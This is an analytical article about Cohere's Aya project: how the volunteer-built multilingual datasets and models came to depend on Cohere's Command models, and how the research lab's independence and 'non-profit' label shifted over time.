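# Aya and Cohere: an open-science project inside a commercial AI company

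## What is Aya, and how was Cohere's research lab set up?

Aya is a family of language models and datasets intended to make generative AI usable in languages other than English. Cohere For AI, the research lab of the Canadian company Cohere, began the project in January 2023 and released the first model, Aya 101, in February 2024. The lab became Cohere Labs in April 2025. Volunteers in more than a hundred countries wrote and corrected the human-annotated part of the first Aya dataset, but the lab that organised them was funded by Cohere, which sells language models. Whether Aya was mainly open science or partly Cohere's business depends largely on how separate the lab was from the company.

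Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, all former students in Toronto, founded Cohere in 2019. Gomez had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, according to the University of Toronto's alumni news. The company sells access to its models to developers, businesses and governments. Jordan Jacobs, whose firm Radical invested in Cohere, told The Logic that it had a "fast-growing customer base" of large enterprises and governments. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) put the company's value at $5.5 billion.

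Developers of language models first train a base model on a very large body of general text. The base model can continue a passage plausibly, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Aya's dataset consists of prompts paired with suitable answers, called completions, and training on such pairs teaches a model to follow instructions. A model has open weights if anyone can download its learned numbers, even if its makers have not published the training data or do not allow commercial use. The licence determines whether commercial use is allowed. Apache 2.0 lets people use, alter and sell what it covers, while the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC allows use with credit but not for commercial purposes.

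### From for.ai to Cohere For AI

Cohere's research lab grew out of for.ai, a distributed research group that some friends, classmates and engineers set up in 2017. The group put people new to AI in touch with experienced researchers. According to Cohere Labs' website, Gomez and Zhang were among its founders, and they started Cohere two years later. In June 2022 the group returned as Cohere For AI, with a corporate sponsor and research jobs to fill.

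Cohere For AI (2022) announced its launch on 14 June as "a non-profit research lab and community" for open-source, fundamental research in machine learning. Its head was Sara Hooker, until then a research scientist at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. She had also founded Delta Analytics, a nonprofit through which data scientists volunteer for other nonprofits. Hooker said she wanted to change "how, where, and by whom research is done". When VentureBeat asked her what success would look like in a year or two, she described a brilliant engineer from a place with no access to the field joining one of the lab's programmes. By 2025 the lab had senior researchers in Brazil, Colombia, Germany, Denmark and the United States.

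VentureBeat's launch-day article also gives the fullest account of the terms. The lab would rely on Cohere for funding and resources, have a nonprofit structure, and keep a "distinct separation" from the company to preserve its independence. The article doesn't explain what the separation consisted of, and it mentions no board, no endowment or fixed term of funding, and no rule on who could approve the lab's publications or decide how to license its models. The press release mentions neither funding from Cohere nor independence from it. It sent job applicants to Cohere's recruitment page and journalists to a Cohere email address.

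The two organisations also shared leadership. Fortune reported that Gomez and Frosst had personally invited Hooker to run the lab. By the time Aya 101 came out, she was both head of the lab and Cohere's vice-president of research, VentureBeat reported in February 2024. These ties make a strict separation hard to believe, though they aren't evidence that the company interfered with the lab's research. Cohere For AI's independence probably depended more on trust and habit than on structure.

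### Was the lab legally a nonprofit?

Journalists took up the word "nonprofit", and Fortune's profile of Hooker still used it in March 2025, a month before the renaming. A University of Edinburgh page, Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Cohere*, makes the stronger claim that the lab was a "registered non-profit", and a company profile, World Economic Forum's *Cohere*, uses nearly the same phrase. Neither page gives a register, a country or a registration number. The Edinburgh text is partly in the first person ("our mission", "We are committed"), so Cohere probably supplied it, in which case it doesn't independently confirm the claim.

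No registration, separate board or set of accounts for Cohere For AI has come to light, and the public descriptions of it as "nonprofit" could mean either of two things. It could be a registered nonprofit corporation, which is a legal entity with its own directors, who owe their duties to it and not to a sponsor. Or it could be a research team inside a for-profit company that calls itself nonprofit because it has nothing to sell, in which case the company's management could reorganise or close it like any other team. Researchers at the lab treated it as a separate institution when they published, listing "Cohere" and "Cohere For AI" as different affiliations, but an affiliation on a paper has no legal force.

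### The volunteers and their data

Aya grew out of the lab's open-science community, a network of independent researchers who met mostly online. Aya is the Twi word for fern, a symbol of endurance. In a public call for volunteers, Cohere For AI (2023) asked for teachers, linguists and "everyday citizens" fluent in languages other than English. It promised to release the models, the training data and the collection tool, and described the project as "led and supported with compute and resources by Cohere For AI".

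*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest record of what followed. Over eight months, 2,997 people in 119 countries registered on the Aya Annotation Platform, a website built for the project that worked on phones and computers. Six volunteer regional leads and 84 "language ambassadors" recruited speakers and ran weekly meetings. The project deliberately did not screen registered users for knowledge of AI, and many contributed only an example or two, but press coverage tended to call them "3,000 researchers", as in Axios' *New AI polyglot launched to help fill massive language gap in field*.

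Contributors could write a new prompt and completion, edit an existing pair, or rate someone else's edit. The organisers loaded the site with about a million machine-translated pairs from 19 public datasets as starting material. The finished Aya Dataset has 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, 31 of which have few digital resources. It includes only languages that received at least 50 contributions. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of the pairs from scratch. The other 65,270 are edits, two-thirds of them to pairs that other volunteers had written.

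Coverage of the 65 languages is very uneven. Malagasy has 14,597 examples and Kurdish has 79. For 12 languages, five or fewer people supplied all the examples, and Zulu and Sindhi had only one volunteer each. A model trained on this dataset therefore learns Sindhi from one person's contributions, a weakness that Singh and colleagues acknowledge. War also affected coverage. A group of 35 Burmese speakers started strongly but withdrew as civil war spread in Myanmar, and the ambassador for Armenian also dropped out because of a conflict.

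Volunteers received points and recognition, not wages. An original pair earned two points and an edit up to three, a leaderboard ranked everyone, and a bot on the chat service Discord named the day's top ten. Certificates and Aya clothing followed at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions. Halfway through, the organisers added a quality measure, the Aya Score:

Score = w₁E + w₂C, where w₁ = max(0, Q − 3) and w₂ = T₊ / T

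Here E is the number of edits a person made and C the number of original pairs. Q is the average mark, from 1 to 5, that other volunteers gave the edits, and T₊/T is the share of ratings on the person's original pairs that were positive. A mark of 3 meant "no noticeable difference", so someone whose edits averaged 3 or less got nothing for them. Someone with 100 edits averaging 4.5 and 200 originals with 80% approval would score 150 + 160 = 310. Completions grew markedly longer after the score was introduced. This was partly intended, as the guidelines encouraged full sentences instead of one-word answers, but length is only loosely related to quality. Singh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between an example's length and its approval rate.

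Peer review did not catch every misunderstanding. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic without phrasing them as instructions, instead using part of a text as the prompt and the rest as the answer. Overall, though, annotators approved about 81% of the volunteers' original Aya pairs, compared with about 50% for xP3, an earlier multilingual collection.

The project credited its volunteers generously by the standards of data work. Cohere For AI's booklet about the project, *Accelerating multilingual AI through open science*, lists ambassadors, top scorers and "quality champions" by name, and several volunteers co-authored the research papers. Singh, the dataset paper's first author, is listed as a member of the lab's community, not as an employee. Some volunteers got no gifts, because couriers would not ship to Somalia or Yemen and sending a T-shirt to Palestine would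 have cost an estimated 294 US dollars.

Singh and colleagues argue that contributors acted out of "community, identity, and social justice" and not for money. They cite, for example, the Telugu ambassador who made sure the data included Sathakams, a traditional form of verse that chatbots handle badly. But they ran the project themselves, and their paper reports no survey of the contributors as a whole. The volunteers' motives also don't show how much their unpaid work was worth to Cohere.

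### The larger collection and Aya 101

The 204,114 figure often appears beside another, 513 million, which is the number of prompt-and-completion pairs in the Aya Collection. The collection covers 114 languages, and the team produced most of it automatically. For 44 existing datasets, fluent speakers wrote templates, which are reusable sentence patterns that turn a stored record, such as a film review and its rating, into a prompt and a completion. The team also used a translation model to translate 19 other datasets into 101 languages. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about AI, correctly inferred on the day of release that most of the data was automatically generated. People individually wrote or edited about 0.04% of the pairs. Zhang announced on X that Cohere was releasing "human demonstrations across 100+ languages", but the individually written or edited pairs cover 65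 languages.

The difference matters because machine translation makes mistakes. The project hired professional editors to check automatic translations of a set of test prompts from English into six languages. They changed 41% of the prompts in Arabic and 86.5% in Russian, with the other four languages in between. Many of the changes were small, but in Russian the editors altered more than a third of the words. The editors earned 30 Canadian dollars an hour, Cohere's standard rate for annotators on complex tasks. The volunteers, whose writing and editing also required a fluent speaker's judgement, received T-shirts instead of pay.

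Aya 101 was released together with the dataset. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi et al., 2024) describes how the team made it by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter version of mT5, a base model that Google had trained on text in 101 languages. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network.) The choice of mT5 determined which languages Aya 101 could cover. Senegalese volunteers and others had contributed enough Wolof for the dataset, but the team left it out of the training because it was not among mT5's languages.

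The fine-tuning mixture held 203 million examples, of which roughly one in a thousand (199,500) were the volunteers' pairs. Most of the rest came from an enlarged version of xP3. Üstün and colleagues compared Aya 101 with mT0x, a model with the same base, size and languages but a narrower set of fine-tuning data. Aya 101 did 13.1% better on tasks that require choosing an answer and 11.7% better on those that require writing one, and human judges in seven languages preferred its responses about 75% of the time. Since the two models share a base, the gains must come from the fine-tuning, though the comparison does not show how much the volunteers' pairs contributed. The lab released the model and the data under Apache 2.0, so anyone, including Cohere and its competitors, could build products with them.

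### What Cohere supplied

The lab provided the computing power, presumably at Cohere's expense, since it relied on the company for its resources. Cohere also contributed staff. Of the dataset paper's 33 authors, six list Cohere itself as their affiliation, four list Cohere For AI, fourteen belong to the lab's volunteer community, and nine come from universities and other outside organisations. This mixed team built the annotation platform, ran it at a for.ai web address and published its code. Company staff were more prominent at the end of the project. The booklet credits a large "public release and engineering team", which included all three of Cohere's founders, with deploying and hosting the model, planning the launch event and producing a documentary.

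Cohere also contributed synthetic data to the model's training mixture. Its commercial model, Command, generated the data, which the team then translated into 93 languages. This came to 6.8 million examples, about 34 for every one that the volunteers supplied.

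## How did Aya come to depend on Cohere's Command models?

Aya first used Cohere's models as a source of training data, and three months later began using them as its base models. For Aya 101, the team needed a base model already trained on as many languages as possible, because a model has great difficulty learning a language during fine-tuning if its original training didn't include that language. Üstün and colleagues chose Google's mT5 mainly for that reason. They knew that newer models were stronger than mT5, which dated from 2019, but no other open model that could generate text covered as many languages.

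Command's synthetic examples for Aya 101, which the team called ShareGPT-Command, began as prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT and posted on the website ShareGPT. The team discarded ChatGPT's answers because OpenAI's terms forbade training on them. It also removed prompts that were very long, contained links or weren't in English. Command then answered the remaining 61,872 prompts in English before the machine translation. Its answers averaged 1,080 characters, compared with 501 for the volunteers' pairs.

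Aya 101's training didn't draw on its sources in proportion to their size, so the 34-to-1 ratio of Command examples to volunteer examples is a poor guide to what the model learned from. The team tried three mixes of 25 million training samples. The volunteers' pairs made up 25% of the first mix and the Command examples 15%. These shares were 20% and 10% in the second mix, and 10% and 22.5% in the third. In the first two mixes, the model saw the volunteers' work more often than Command's. At 25%, each of the 199,500 volunteer pairs came up about 31 times.

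### A new base and fewer languages

By May 2024 the lab had given up mT5. *Aya 23* (Aryabumi, Dang et al., 2024) criticizes mT5 because its knowledge was several years out of date and many newer models performed better. The paper's examples of better models are Cohere's Command R+ and Command R, followed by the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families from other companies. It doesn't explain why the lab picked Command from this list. Command's language coverage and the lab's place at Cohere were probably both reasons.

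Aya 23 came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 35 billion parameters. The larger is "a further fine-tuned version of Cohere Command R". Aryabumi and colleagues don't name the model behind the smaller one, but it belongs to the same series. Cohere had therefore already done the pretraining, usually the most expensive part of making a language model. Google had done the pretraining for Aya 101, but it had no part in the Aya project and sold nothing through it.

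The number of languages fell from 101 to 23. The technical argument for covering fewer is the "curse of multilinguality". All of a model's languages share a fixed number of parameters. Training on one language can improve a model's performance in others up to a point, but a model that covers very many languages tends to do worse in each than a model of the same size that covers a few. Aryabumi and colleagues describe Aya 23 as an experiment in "depth vs breadth".

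The curse is a reason to cover fewer languages, but the team chose these 23 because they were the languages in Command R's pretraining and adding languages later is hard. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a later model, lists the same 23 and calls them "key languages of global business". Hindi is the only South Asian language among them, and none are from sub-Saharan Africa. Malagasy, for which volunteers had written so much, was no longer covered. Aryabumi and colleagues acknowledge that the selection underrepresents Asia and Africa.

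### What went into Aya 23

The team assembled its fine-tuning data from four sources:

| Source | Examples | Share of pool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Existing datasets, turned into prompts and answers with templates | 55.7 million | 95.2% |
| Answers written by Command R+ | 1.63 million | 2.8% |
| Machine translations of English datasets | 1.1 million | 1.9% |
| Pairs written or edited by volunteers | 55,000 | 0.1% |

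Aya 23 used only 55,000 of the 204,000 pairs in the volunteers' dataset, the ones in its 23 languages. The Command R+ examples outnumbered these pairs by about 30 to 1.

For Aya 101, Command wrote only in English, and a separate program translated its text. For Aya 23, the team translated the prompts and had Command R+ answer them directly in each of the 23 languages. Aya 23 could therefore learn how to phrase an answer in Turkish or Korean from Cohere's own model, without mistakes introduced by translating the answers. It could also pick up Command R+'s mistakes in those languages.

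As with Aya 101, we can't infer from the size of each source how often the model trained on it. Fine-tuning ran for 13,200 steps, each an update to the model's parameters, and used about 10.5 million samples from a pool of 58.5 million. A random draw would have included roughly 9,900 volunteer pairs and 293,000 answers from Command R+. The team may well have favoured the volunteers' pairs, as it did in the Aya 101 trials, but Aryabumi and colleagues' account of the training gives no weights.

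### How much better was it?

In the team's 2024 tests, the 35-billion-parameter version of Aya 23 outperformed Aya 101, but it is also nearly three times as large. In relative terms, its scores were up to 14% higher on tasks that require choosing an answer and up to 20% higher on tasks that require writing one. On multilingual MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 58.2%, a relative gain of 41.6%. On school mathematics problems, its score was 6.6 times as high.

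The smaller model is a more informative comparison because it has 8 billion parameters, fewer than Aya 101's 13 billion. It scored 48.2% on MMLU. It also solved 36.6% of the mathematics problems, while Aya 101 solved 8.1%. The two models tied on summarisation.

With OpenAI's GPT-4 as judge, the smaller model's answers beat Aya 101's in 82.4% of comparisons across ten languages. Professional human raters, working in five languages, preferred the smaller model's answers 50.8% of the time and Aya 101's 35.6% of the time, with the rest ties. In English, they slightly favoured Aya 101. The raters saw unfinished versions of Aya 23, and Aryabumi and colleagues expected the final ones to do better. Even so, 82.4% probably overstates how often people would prefer the smaller model.

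None of these results show how much Aya gained from Command and how much from dropping 78 languages, because the team changed both at once, along with the model's size, the synthetic data and the length of the fine-tuning. Separating the two main causes would require fine-tuning mT5 on the 23 languages alone, or pretraining a Command-like model on all 101, with everything else held constant. Aryabumi and colleagues report no such experiment and credit both the stronger base model and the narrower focus.

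The mathematics scores suggest that the base mattered a great deal. In English, which both models handle well, the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 solved 48% of the problems and Aya 101 solved 10%. Aya 101's base, mT5, was pretrained without computer code, which may have hurt its reasoning. But English also shares each model's capacity with the other languages, so this isn't a clean test either.

Aya 23 was also less likely than Aya 101 to help with harmful requests. GPT-4 rated 84% of Aya 101's responses to a set of such requests as harmful, compared with 52% for the smaller Aya 23 model and 26% for the larger. The team had not fine-tuned Aya 23 specifically for safety, and the only safety examples in the fine-tuning data were those that happened to be among Command R+'s answers.

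### The special exception

Cohere's terms of use, like OpenAI's, prohibited people from training models on its models' output, but the lab did so with permission. Üstün and colleagues write that they received "a special exception" for Aya 101, and Aryabumi and colleagues report another for the Aya 23 releases. Neither team says who at Cohere granted its exception or on what conditions.

The exception can be read as a sign that the lab was separate from Cohere, since a company doesn't normally need to exempt itself from its own terms. It also gave the lab permission that an outside group could not count on. Researchers elsewhere could download the Aya data and try it on another base model, as Üstün and colleagues encouraged them to do, but they would have needed Cohere's permission to repeat the Aya 23 recipe by collecting new answers from Command R+.

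The author lists also shifted toward Cohere. The Aya 101 paper had 17 authors, of whom five gave the lab as their affiliation, three gave Cohere, and nine came from the volunteer community or universities. The Aya 23 paper had 16, eight from the lab and eight from the company, and none signed as a member of the community. The volunteers had finished collecting data by then, and the new work consisted largely of adapting Cohere's models, so the community contributed to Aya 23 mostly through the data it had already collected.

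### Aya Expanse and Aya Vision

The next models, Aya Expanse, kept the arrangement. SiliconANGLE's *Cohere announces Aya Expanse multilingual AI model family for researchers* (2024) covered the release on 24 October, crediting Cohere in the headline and "the nonprofit research lab" in the first sentence. *Aya Expanse* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes models of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters that cover the same 23 languages and are built on the Command series that Cohere had updated that August. Of the paper's 45 authors, 33 list Cohere as their affiliation, 11 list the lab, and one, Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst, lists both. The list may be this long partly because it credits people who worked on the underlying Command models.

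The lab's own research had a larger part in Aya Expanse than in Aya 23. Dang and colleagues describe three methods:

- **Data arbitrage** draws synthetic answers from several "teacher" models, since no single model is best in every language. The team trained a pool of models for different groups of languages and had all of them answer each prompt. A reward model, which estimates how good an answer is, then picked the one to train on.
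- **Preference training** shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and adjusts it towards the better one. The team first used answers left over from the arbitrage stage, then went through three rounds with fresh answers from the model itself.
- **Merging** averages the parameters of separately trained models. The team trained models on different language families, with English, Spanish and French common to all of them, and combined the results.

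Dang and colleagues measured the smaller Aya Expanse model after each training stage by comparing its answers with those of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Aya 23 had won 39.1% of such comparisons. Fine-tuning on arbitrage data raised the figure to 48.2%, merging added 5.1 points and preference training another 7.1, for a final 60.4%. Dang and colleagues credit the first gain to arbitrage, but Aya Expanse also had a newer Command base than Aya 23, so some of those 9.1 points may come from Cohere's base model. The later gains are easier to credit to the methods, because each stage started from the result of the previous one. Dang and colleagues call the reward model "internal" but don't say whether the lab or the company built it.

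Aya Vision, released in March 2025, could answer questions about images in the same 23 languages. It joined an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, to an existing language model. The smaller version took its language model from Command R7B, and the larger version took its language model from Aya Expanse 32B, which was itself derived from Command.

### Tiny Aya gets its own base

Tiny Aya, released in February 2026, broke the pattern by using a new base model. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 3.35 billion parameters, pretrained on 6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). It covers 70 languages, including Malagasy and Wolof, the latter of which was missing from Aya 101.

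Having its own base let the team support these languages from the very first step, the tokenizer, which does the dividing. Tokenizers tend to split languages they have seen little of into many small pieces, which makes text in those languages slower and more expensive to process. To counter this, the team set each language's share of the tokenizer's training text with a formula:

wᵢ = (dᵢ × bᵢ) / Σ(dₙ × bₙ)

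Here dᵢ is a weight for how much data language i has, and bᵢ is a weight for its "bucket", the group of languages that share its family and script. The sum runs over all languages, so the shares add up to 1. Suppose there were only two languages, with data weights 0.9 and 0.1 and bucket weights 0.2 and 0.8. The products would be 0.18 and 0.08, and the smaller language's share would rise from 10% to about 31%.

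Tiny Aya is less than half the size of the smaller Aya 23 and covers three times as many languages. It still translated better than Google's slightly larger Gemma 3 4B in 46 of 55 languages. So, at least by 2026, the curse of multilinguality did not require limiting a model to 23 languages. The team still made some allowance for it by releasing three regional models alongside a general one. Each regional model was made by merging the general model with one trained on a cluster of languages, such as those of South Asia.

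Much of Tiny Aya nevertheless came from Cohere. Its architecture "closely follows the core design choices" of Command A, and its pretraining text included proprietary sources. For fine-tuning, the team translated prompts with either Command A Translate or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whichever did better in a given language. For part of the data, Command A, DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemma 3 each answered the prompt, and Command A then combined the best parts of the three answers into one.

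Cohere Labs lists "Cohere and Cohere Labs" as joint developers on the base model's download page. Of the 26 authors, 14 are from the company and 12 are from the lab. Some of the company's authors had come from the lab. Viraat Aryabumi, a first author of *Aya 23*, had moved to Cohere by the time of *Aya Expanse*, and *Tiny Aya* lists Ahmet Üstün, who led the work on Aya 101, under Cohere.

Later Aya models have started from this base. Cohere Labs' *Tiny Aya Vision* adds an image encoder to it and takes its ratio of English to multilingual training data from Aya Vision. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) extends the amount of text the base can handle at once from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, then uses it for experiments on reasoning in different languages. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Tiny Aya En-Thinker* describes a version, again developed jointly by the company and the lab, that reasons in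 English about questions in 44 other languages.

### From Aya back to Command

Methods also passed from Aya to Cohere's commercial models, and the clearest case is data arbitrage. Odumakinde and colleagues developed it in *Multilingual Arbitrage* (2024), using the smaller Aya 23 model as the student. They translated 10,000 English prompts into seven languages, had teacher models answer them, and fine-tuned Aya 23 on the 70,000 results. The lab then used the method for Aya Expanse. *Command A* lists "multilingual data arbitrage" among the ways Cohere collected multilingual training data for its 111-billion-parameter business model, and cites both the arbitrage and the Aya Expanse work.

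Cohere also used a technique it calls "very similar to multilingual arbitrage". It had all of Command A's specialised "expert" models answer a set of prompts, scored the answers with its reward models and trained on the best. Human evaluators found that these answers could match or beat the human-written ones in many multilingual datasets. If that holds generally, a company would need volunteers like Aya's less for ordinary prompts, though it would still need fluent speakers to check the results.

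Cohere also tested Command A on m-ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that the Aya Expanse team had translated from English. Averaged over the 23 languages, Command A won 78.9% of comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 53.4% with DeepSeek-V3, as judged by another language model. The lab's benchmark gave Cohere evidence of Command A's quality in languages other than English.

Other similarities are weaker evidence of a transfer. Command A and Aya Expanse share a list of languages, but that list came from Command R. Both teams merged separately trained models, but many groups use this technique, and Cohere cites the lab's paper on it as only one of several.

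There is no comparable evidence that Cohere trained Command A on the volunteers' own sentences. In describing its multilingual data, Cohere mentions paid annotators, machine translation and "templated public datasets", but doesn't name the Aya Dataset or the Aya Collection. The public datasets could include parts of the collection, which any company was free to use. Cohere also doesn't say how much the arbitrage data improved Command A, so the commercial value of that transfer is unknown.

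## What changed when Cohere For AI became Cohere Labs?

Cohere For AI became Cohere Labs in April 2025, a month after it released Aya Vision. The new name drops the reference to for.ai, the lab's forerunner. On its main page on Cohere's website, *Shaping the frontier of ML research*, the lab writes, "We renamed to Cohere Labs in April 2025." It gives no reason there, though the page links to a video about the lab's history. No written announcement of the renaming has been found.

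That sentence replaced a more confusing one from June 2025, in which Cohere Labs wrote that the old name had lasted "until April 2025, when we started our journey as Cohere Labs". This could have suggested that a new organisation had begun that month. By August the lab had moved the start of its "journey" back to June 2022 and treated April 2025 as only a change of name. The later version fits the facts better, because Hooker was still in charge after April, and the Aya models, the open-science community and the lab's training programme for new researchers all continued.

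### The word "non-profit"

The lab was already presenting itself as Cohere's before it changed its name in April 2025. At its launch in 2022, Cohere For AI called itself "a non-profit research lab and community". By March 2025, it was calling itself "Cohere's non-profit research lab" in Cohere For AI's *Exploring the unknown, together*, its profile on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. In the April 2025 version, Cohere Labs' *Exploring the unknown, together*, the lab changed only its name in that sentence. It was still using the sentence on Cohere's website in June.

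The word "non-profit" disappeared from the website's main research page between June and mid-August 2025, when a redesigned page replaced the old one. The new text, in Cohere Labs' *Shaping the frontier of ML research*, describes what the lab does ("pushes the boundaries of fundamental ML research") but not what kind of organisation it is. The redesign replaced nearly all of the old wording, so it is weak evidence of a deliberate decision to drop "non-profit".

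The 2026 version of the Hugging Face profile, Cohere Labs' *Exploring the unknown, together*, is better evidence. It repeats the old sentence without one word, so the lab is now "Cohere's research lab". The shortened sentence also appears on the application form for Cohere Labs' *Catalyst Grant Program*. Somebody probably removed the word on purpose, though neither Cohere nor the lab has explained why.

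In June 2026, Cohere Labs still called itself "Cohere's non-profit research lab" on its Scholars Program page. The page may have been out of date. Its count of three groups of scholars since 2023 probably leaves out the group that started in January 2026.

Journalists also kept calling the lab a non-profit after it had started to drop the word. Hemmadi (2025) called it "a non-profit arm" of Cohere in *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau*, an August report for The Logic. A month later, *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*, published by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, called it Cohere's "non-profit research division". Neither article mentions a registration, and in both the term could have come from the lab's earlier descriptions of itself.

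None of this shows that the lab's legal form changed, since it was never clear what that form was. Dissolving a registered nonprofit or merging it into Cohere would normally take a formal legal step, and there is no known record of one. More likely, the lab was always a team inside the company, and dropping "non-profit" only made the description more accurate. This is an inference, but it fits the fact that the lab used the word freely on one page and left it off another.

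Cohere's descriptions also treat the lab as part of the company. In *Research Scholar*, a job advert for the 2026 programme, Cohere describes the lab as "the dedicated research arm of Cohere". In its company history, Cohere writes that in 2022 "we launched Cohere Labs, our open science initiative", although the lab was then called Cohere For AI. The 2022 launch announcement, by contrast, presented the lab as speaking on its own behalf.

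By late 2026 the lab and the company were also publishing in the same places. Cohere Labs' *Research Papers* page lists work by both the lab's team and Cohere's technical staff. The lab's Hugging Face account includes North Small Translate, a translation model that is also in the product menu on Cohere's website. This mixing began before the management changes of August 2025, since the lab already listed Command A among "our models" that June. The overlap makes the lab's output harder to distinguish from Cohere's, but a shared account doesn't show who decides what the lab studies.

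### A new head and a new reporting line

On Monday 11 August 2025, Hooker announced that she would leave in September. That Thursday, Cohere announced a US$500 million funding round at a US$6.8 billion valuation and the appointment of Joelle Pineau as its first chief AI officer. Pineau, a computer scientist in Montreal, had led Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), Meta's network of research labs, until May. Hemmadi reported that she would lead Cohere's research on improving its technology, advise on new products and oversee Cohere Labs. Cohere confirmed to BetaKit that the lab was part of her job.

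In September Cohere promoted Marzieh Fadaee to head of the lab, where she had worked under Hooker. Fadaee, who lives in Amsterdam, had led research on language processing at the Dutch start-up Zeta Alpha before joining Cohere as a senior research scientist in early 2023. In her announcement she wrote that the lab was about "advancing open science, tackling fundamental research questions, and sharing knowledge broadly", and that she looked forward to writing its "next chapter" with Pineau. BetaKit asked Cohere about its strategy for the lab but had received no answer by the time it published.

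Fadaee's statement is close to what Hooker promised in 2022, when she spoke of opening up research to people outside the usual institutions. Since August 2025, however, Pineau has been responsible for both the lab and the research behind Cohere's products, which is harder to reconcile with the "distinct separation" from Cohere described at the launch in VentureBeat's *Google Brain alum to helm new nonprofit AI research lab*. If an Aya project and a product needed the same researchers or computing time, she would have an interest in both. Nobody has reported such a conflict, but the separation described in 2022 should have made one less likely.

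It is unclear how much of this was new. Hooker was already a Cohere vice-president while she ran the lab. It isn't publicly known whom she reported to, and the lab may always have answered to someone in Cohere's management. Hemmadi and BetaKit also don't say what Pineau's oversight covers. She might approve the lab's projects, papers and licences, or only set its budget and appoint its head. The reports show that the lab now has a named superior with product responsibilities, but not that it has lost control of its research.

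Cohere's research was under commercial pressure at the time. Zeff (2025), in *Cohere hires long-time Meta research head Joelle Pineau*, wrote that the company's models had fallen behind the best available and that its business had not grown like its competitors'. Pineau told The Logic that Cohere's researchers would improve the company's models using feedback from early customers of North, its system for building AI agents. She was talking about Cohere's research team, not specifically about the lab. But she also had experience running the sort of lab Cohere Labs describes itself as, because FAIR did fundamental research inside a much larger company.

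Tiny Aya, the lab's first Aya release under the new management, came out five months after Fadaee's promotion and covers many languages that Cohere's Command A does not. That doesn't suggest an immediate turn towards Cohere's customers, but it is only one project and may have begun while Hooker was still in charge.

The renaming should not be credited with any of this. The lab changed its name four months before Pineau's appointment, and no report of either event connects the two. Cohere had also removed the word "non-profit" from the main research page by about the time it announced her appointment, so she is unlikely to have ordered that edit. The leadership changes were part of a wider turnover at Cohere. President Martin Kon was leaving, Phil Blunsom was replacing Saurabh Baji as chief technology officer, and François Chadwick became the company's first chief financial officer. Turnover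 on that scale probably had more to do with the company as a whole than with the lab.

Hooker stayed through September to oversee applications to the Scholars Program. She then started a company, Adaption Labs, with Sudip Roy, formerly Cohere's senior director of inference (running trained models). According to BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup*, they want to build AI that keeps learning without the computing budgets of the largest developers. Neither BetaKit nor Hemmadi reports that she left because of a dispute about the lab's independence.

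### What happened to the lab's programmes

The open-science community is still running. On 10 November 2026, Cohere Labs' *Open Science Community* was inviting researchers, engineers, linguists, social scientists and "lifelong learners" to apply. The community has its own Hugging Face account, where, according to Cohere Labs, verified members can host their projects. The lab puts the membership at 4,500 people in 150 countries, the same figures it gave in August 2025. These figures don't show whether the community has grown since the management changes, or how many members are active.

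The lab has broadened its grants of access to Cohere's models. In June 2025 it offered "research grants" to academic partners who intended to publish peer-reviewed work. These subsidised their use of Cohere's API, the interface through which other programs send requests to its models. By August it had replaced them with "Catalyst Grants", which offer free access and are also open to civic institutions and other organisations working for the public benefit. Cohere Labs' *Catalyst Grant Program* accepts applications at any time and focuses on education, healthcare, climate change and sustainability. One grant went to researchers at the University of Turku in Finland who use language models to produce learning materials suited to individual students. Another supported Lemy, a tool from a Toronto nonprofit that helps frontline workers find people housing, food and employment services.

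Grant holders generally don't need the lab's approval for their findings, except for research on AI safety or responsible AI. Those who work on safety must immediately report any vulnerability they find and share their papers and datasets at least four weeks before publication. Advance notice gives a developer time to fix a flaw before others can exploit it, and it also lets Cohere see unfavourable results about its own models early. The terms don't mention a right to block publication, but they refer to an "approval process", so it's somewhat unclear what happens if Cohere objects.

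Aya releases continued too, with Tiny Aya and the models built on it, but on 4 April 2026 Cohere stopped offering the older 8-billion-parameter versions of Aya Expanse and Aya Vision through its API. Cohere's *Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B* (2026) recommends three Command models for chat in their place, and no newer Aya model. Cohere retired three of its commercial models for search and text comparison in the same notice, so this looks like routine clearing out of old products. People who had downloaded the Aya weights could still run them on their own machines, but those who relied on Cohere to host a small Aya model had to switch to a Command model or find another host.

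The future of the Scholars Program is less clear. It offers full-time, paid, mostly remote research jobs to people starting their careers, and applicants don't need published papers. Scholars have come from 18 countries and contributed directly to Aya. The lab counts *Aya 23* and *Multilingual Arbitrage* among their 14 published papers. The programme continued after the change of leadership, at least at first. Cohere advertised a term from 12 January to 29 August 2026, with most projects on large-scale problems such as efficiency, multilingual AI and safety.

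On 10 November 2026, the menu on Cohere's website still listed "Research Scholars" alongside the open-science community and the grants. By 4 December, that entry was gone, but the other two remained. Cohere has not publicly explained the change. It may have ended the programme, paused it for a year or just rearranged the menu.

Applications for the Scholars Program normally open in August for a January start, but no advert for a 2027 group has turned up. Cohere's *Research Internship (Winter 2027)* (2026), posted on 26 August 2026, lists a PhD as the required degree, whereas the Scholars Program particularly sought people with little or no research experience. Cohere hasn't described the internship as a replacement for the program. If it turns out to be one, the lab will have lost its main paid route into research for the people Hooker said in 2022 she most wanted to reach.

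## Did Aya serve open science or Cohere's multilingual business?

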